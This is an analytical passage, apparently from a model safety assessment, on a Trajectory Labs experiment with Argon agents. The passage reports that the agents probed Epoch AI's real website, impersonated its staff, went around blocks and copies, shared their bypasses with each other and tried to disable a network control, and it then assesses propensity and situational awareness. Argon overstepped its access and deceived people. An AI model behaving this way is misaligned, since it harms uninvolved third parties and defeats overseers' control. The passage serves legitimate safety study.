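An experiment by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, provided unplanned evidence of how Argon behaves outside Google. The company wanted to see whether Argon agents would break through safety limits to finish a task they couldn't finish honestly. The target was Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Trajectory Labs' own account, reports that the researchers asked roughly 40 agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist. They told the agents never to stop or give up, and left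 the safeguards in Google's developer interface on.

The agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for passwords and evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Over the next three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages. In some messages they posed as real Epoch AI employees, and in others falsely claimed to be engineers who needed the information.

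Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI the next morning, and the two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents worked out that they were using a copy and returned to the real site. When the researchers blocked their access, agents found other ways in and shared what they had learned with one another. In the last round, the researchers moved the agents to an environment with no internet connection, where the agents tried to turn off a simulated control on network access.

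Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events, all in October 2026, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs stressed that it had never told the agents to break into the site or impersonate anyone. It also admitted serious faults in its procedure. It had started without Epoch AI's consent and relied on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own. It now recommends fully isolated environments for all tests of misalignment, even when the model is public and the task is unrelated to cybersecurity.

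#### Propensity

The experiment is good evidence that Argon agents will overreach under pressure. Nobody asked them to deceive Epoch AI's staff, and a person in the same position would probably have reported that the problems didn't exist. The behavior also persisted across several changes of environment.

It is less clear how much of the tendency comes from the model and how much from its instructions. The agents were told never to give up on an impossible task, which left them no acceptable way to finish. Trajectory Labs could separate the two causes by running the same task without that order, or by telling the agents that they may report failure. If the break-in attempts then stopped, they would look mostly like bad instruction-following, but it would be considerably more worrying if they continued.

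The experiment also can't establish a rate of misbehavior because the forty agents weren't independent. They shared what they found, so one agent that discovered a way around a restriction could lead many others to use it. Forty separate runs might have shown far less misbehavior, or the same amount more slowly.

The agents were pursuing their assigned task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had a goal of their own. The episode was therefore much closer to overreach than to scheming, although the agents tried to switch off a control on their own network access, which is the sort of act that Google's threshold concerns.

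#### Stealth and situational awareness

The agents were not stealthy. They averaged about 200 requests a minute, and Epoch AI spotted them before Trajectory Labs got in touch. Posing as an Epoch AI employee in a message to Epoch AI's own staff is also a poor lie, because the staff can check with that colleague.

But this is weak evidence that Argon can't be stealthy, because the agents had no reason to hide and faced no penalty for being noticed. Google's stealth challenges are more informative, since an agent loses something when the overseer catches it.

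The episode counts in the other direction on situational awareness. Some agents recognized that the site in front of them was a copy, inferred that the real one was still reachable, and went looking for it, presumably because they expected the real answers to be there. They made practical use of facts about their surroundings that nobody had prompted them to look for. Their response was also unusual, since Gemini models in Google's earlier simulations usually behaved more safely when they recognized a test.

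The most useful detail for the argument from safeguards may be that the protections in Google's interface were active throughout, yet did not stop 40 conspicuous agents from targeting the website of a third party, Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff noticed, and its private data stayed private, but it had never agreed to be part of the oversight.
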